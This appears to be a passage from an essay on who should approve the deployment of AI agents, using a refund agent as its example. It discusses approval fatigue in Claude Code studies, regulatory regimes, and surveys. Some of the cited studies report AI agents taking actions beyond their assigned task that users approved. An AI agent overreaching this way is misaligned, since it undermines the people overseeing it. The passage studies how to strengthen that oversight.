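Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the law passed, companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. The law had several other parts, and Enron's collapse had also frightened auditors, so the change can't be attributed to certification alone. A unit that wants its agent approved could similarly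 satisfy every item on the form while taking risks the form doesn't cover.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. Parliament first intended to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The government dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps.

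The case closest to launching an agent is the bank TSB's move of 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, after which many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and, in 2023, fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the platform was ready. The supplier had given assurances that Abarca had not done enough to check. A signer at the retailer who accepted the vendor's word that its agent resists prompt injection would be making the same mistake.

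In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have reason to please their regulator. The regime clearly makes it easier to find out who was in charge, but the evidence that it prevents losses is much weaker.

### How approval becomes a habit

Most evidence on people approving AI agents concerns single actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Plans are rarer and give the reader more to think about. Some users probably rejected plans because they wanted different software rather than because they saw a danger, but the gap suggests that people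 may think more carefully about deploying an agent than about approving each of its many routine actions, such as refunds.

Most requests are harmless, so approving 97% of them isn't necessarily careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands.

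Adding the human to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. Anthropic makes the automated check and was explaining why it had become the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and someone protecting their own files might do better. But Anthropic also found that 62% of real users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

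A weak approver is more useful against a long fraud than against one disastrous command. A fraudster who diverts $600 refunds needs thousands of them to steal $5 million. If the approver has a 5% chance of catching each one, the probability that the first 50 all get through is about 8%. The approver would probably stop the fraud before it reached $30,000, provided that one rejection leads someone to look for others. This assumes that the chances of catching each refund are independent. If every diverted refund looks normal on the screen, an approver who misses one will probably miss them all.

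So it matters what the approver's screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of how agents handled users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that showed the command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned the requests off, often because the alternative was answering hundreds in a session. An approver at the retailer who sees only "$600, coffee machine, returned" cannot notice the fraud, but might if the screen also showed that the money was going to an account the customer had never used.

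People don't necessarily do better with rules they wrote themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let participants decide in advance which kinds of action an agent could take freely, only after asking, or never. This group saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that ran, users had approved 133 when asked. A signer who approves the refund agent on condition that "a person will check large refunds" makes a similar choice, because the condition leaves the hard decision to someone busier.

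### What companies report

In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, about four in five wanted approval of AI projects to be both faster and better. The survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, found that 87% thought AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

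Few people would tell a survey that they preferred slow or ineffective controls, so these percentages don't mean much by themselves. Controls can be both fast and effective if firms spend less time on harmless agents and more on those that move money. When managers had to choose their highest priorities, 45% picked strong governance and 26% picked deploying AI as quickly as possible. Also, 37% reported that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision, and a named signature would at least settle that.

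In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives responsible for AI, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Only 61% had clear and consistently applied rules on who decides. The survey doesn't show how many of the delays were worthwhile, and executives who complain about a delayed launch rarely learn what would have happened without the delay.

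Slow approval also tempts people to bypass it. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) cites an EY report in which 47% of AI decision-makers in the United States knew of their organisation bypassing its governance processes to deploy AI faster. In the refund example, customer service would gain about $24,000 by launching secretly instead of waiting six weeks, unless someone found out. IBM's study of breached organisations found that many firms have no approval step.

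Some companies appear to be keeping people involved for longer. VentureBeat asked its readers whether AI agents could put certain changes into live systems based on automated tests, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that either allowed this or was building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it for some low-risk changes and 24% planned to. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

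A change that large in one month is hard to believe. VentureBeat surveyed two different groups of volunteers, and 140 people answered in August. The mix of job titles doesn't explain the fall, because it also appeared among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the groups might explain it.

In the August survey, 61% of the organisations that tested agents before deployment had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The survey didn't count how many passed and worked properly. Still, a list of passed tests leaves out information the signer needs, and a trial on real refunds with a low cap would supply some of it.

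### Singapore's guidance and the EU's duties

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations, so it does not require anyone to sign off. IMDA's framework sets out four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or only observe.

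These levels would give the retailer's signer something more precise to approve than "human oversight". For example, the signer could approve the refund agent on the condition that a person decides on refunds above $500 and observes the rest. IMDA's update also recommends tracking how often approvers override the agent and how quickly they respond. An approver who accepts 300 refunds in a row, at four seconds each, isn't checking them. A low override rate alone is harder to interpret because the agent may be right, so a firm would still plant some bad refunds to see whether approvers catch them.

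The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. A company that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

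The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the retailer would owe none of these duties for it. The duties would apply if it used an agent to shortlist job applicants. Even then, the Act doesn't generally require a named manager to approve the launch. It does require that overseers have authority and support, which is more useful because it gives an overworked approver grounds to ask for more time.

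### When the approver takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what it did. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The same can happen to the person who signs off on an agent.

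A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why such cases are difficult. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings and had poor safety procedures. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone, so the blame wasn't misplaced. But Uber had relied on one person to watch a car that could go hours without needing help, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

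The employee who approved the diverted $600 refund is in a similar position. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and the approver gets 200 refunds a day. Checking them all would take ten hours, so the approver has to skim. Whoever set that workload made it impossible to check every refund properly in a normal working day. If the approver is fired after the fraud, the directors may believe they have dealt with its cause, but the next approver will get the same 200 refunds a day.

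The sign-off can record the approver's workload, the information on their screen and their power to stop the agent. The senior person who signs then answers for those conditions, and the approver answers only for refunds they had the time and information to judge. At three minutes each, an approver working six hours a day can check 120 refunds. If more than that need approval, the retailer would have to add a second approver, raise the threshold for approval or give the agent a smaller role, and the signer would have to choose one before launch.
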